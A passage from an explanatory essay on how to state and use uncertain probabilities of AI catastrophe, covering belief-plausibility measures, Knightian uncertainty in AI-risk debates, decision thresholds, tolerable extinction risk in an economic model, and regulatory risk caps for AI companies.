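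Different rules can give varied and strange results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows 1% for a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes it certain.

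Lohn also concedes that people may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, which they have more practice estimating, and that the two measures may not bound the probability when evidence conflicts. The aim is to communicate uncertainty better, and Lohn accepts that probability may sometimes be the best tool for that.

### Talking to people who distrust forecasts

A number can also mislead when the speaker and the listener disagree about what it includes. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, explains that some people report exactly what their model implies, while others first adjust for what the model can't foresee. For example, someone in 1823 who tried to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have thought of computer science. Ngo calls this kind of uncertainty Knightian and, unlike Cowen, is willing to estimate roughly how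 large it is.

When someone reports a 90% chance of doom directly from their model, a listener who expects the number to allow for the model being wrong thinks they are claiming to predict the future with impossible precision. The two then argue about whether anyone can know such things and never discuss the reasons for concern about AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

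He advises talking about the model, by saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead of "we're all going to die". Listeners can then ask about those paths, regardless of whether they would put the risk at 10% or 90%. Anyone who gives a number should say whether it includes an allowance for the unknown.

Ngo thinks the best explicit format has three parts, much like Lohn's triplet. Suppose someone gives a claim 50% true, 10% false and 40% Knightian uncertainty. People often think the burden of proof is on those who say "true", so they add the Knightian part to "false" and report 50%. If they put the burden on the other side, they would report 90% for the same view.

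One commenter preferred to list the ways a model could fail, such as AGI being too expensive to run in large numbers. Such a list gives the listener something definite to dispute, but Ngo replied that the deepest doubts are about whether today's concepts will be relevant at all. Another commenter thought that the two sides disagree about how to reason, and aren't just misunderstanding each other. Ngo accepted this but doubted that it matters much once people discuss AI in detail.

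### Ranges and decision thresholds

Forecasters who can't defend a single figure may still be able to defend a range, and often that is enough. What matters is whether the range contains the threshold, the probability at which the best decision changes. Take a forecaster who is confident only that the risk is between 1% and 20%, and precautions that would each prevent $10 trillion of harm:

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the risk is above | Decision for a range of 1% to 20% |
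|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Take it |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Undecided |
| $5 trillion | 50% | Don't take it |

Only the $1 trillion decision would benefit from a more precise estimate. If the government can't wait for one, it needs either a single probability or a rule such as preparing for the highest probability in the range. Lohn's range of 0.1% to 99.7% is much less useful, because the cheapest precaution only breaks even at the lower end and the range doesn't settle the other two decisions.

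### How much risk would be tolerable?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a threshold for the largest decision of all, whether to build AI that could take over the running of the world. They imagine a planner who acts for the whole of humanity. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by 30% a year if the AI is aligned, and everyone dies at once if it isn't. The planner is indifferent when:

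(1 − p) × value of the future with aligned AI = value of the future without a takeover

The solution for p is the highest tolerable probability of extinction. It depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable probability of extinction |
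|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is 1 or less, the value of wealth grows without limit, so enough of it can make up for almost any danger. Above 1, that value has a maximum. The baseline results imply that people today already enjoy about 99.5% of this maximum, so even enormous growth can add very little.

The 99.5% figure is questionable. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, but their results imply starting consumption of about 47,000 times that amount, a number that looks more like dollars a year. If people today consumed 100 times what they need to survive, the same equation would give a tolerable risk of about 6%.

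With a threshold of 0.28%, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, who finished at 0.12%, would go ahead with building such AI, and the median concerned participant, at 20%, would not. With a threshold of 45% both would go ahead, and with one of 0.001% neither would. People who argue about whether to build such AI may therefore disagree less about the probability of catastrophe than about how much good further growth would do.

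Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody could stop AI. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would then give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% annual growth, that sacrifice sets living standards back by only about seven years.

A government could also limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has suggested a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Over a year, one company at the cap would create a risk of about 11%, and three would create a risk of about 30%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator could enforce such a cap without delaying AI so long that a rival country catches up.

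In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without new safety research. At the assumed rate of progress, even a company that used all its computing power for safety would need 17.2 months to close the gap. The company has at most 30 months, with 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive as assumed. The regulator needs good reason to think that productivity is above this minimum, but doesn't need a precise estimate of it.

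The assessors would still have to put a number on each company's monthly risk, the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The choice of cap also matters, because one company at the 1% limit would create more than three times as much risk in a month as Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would accept in total.
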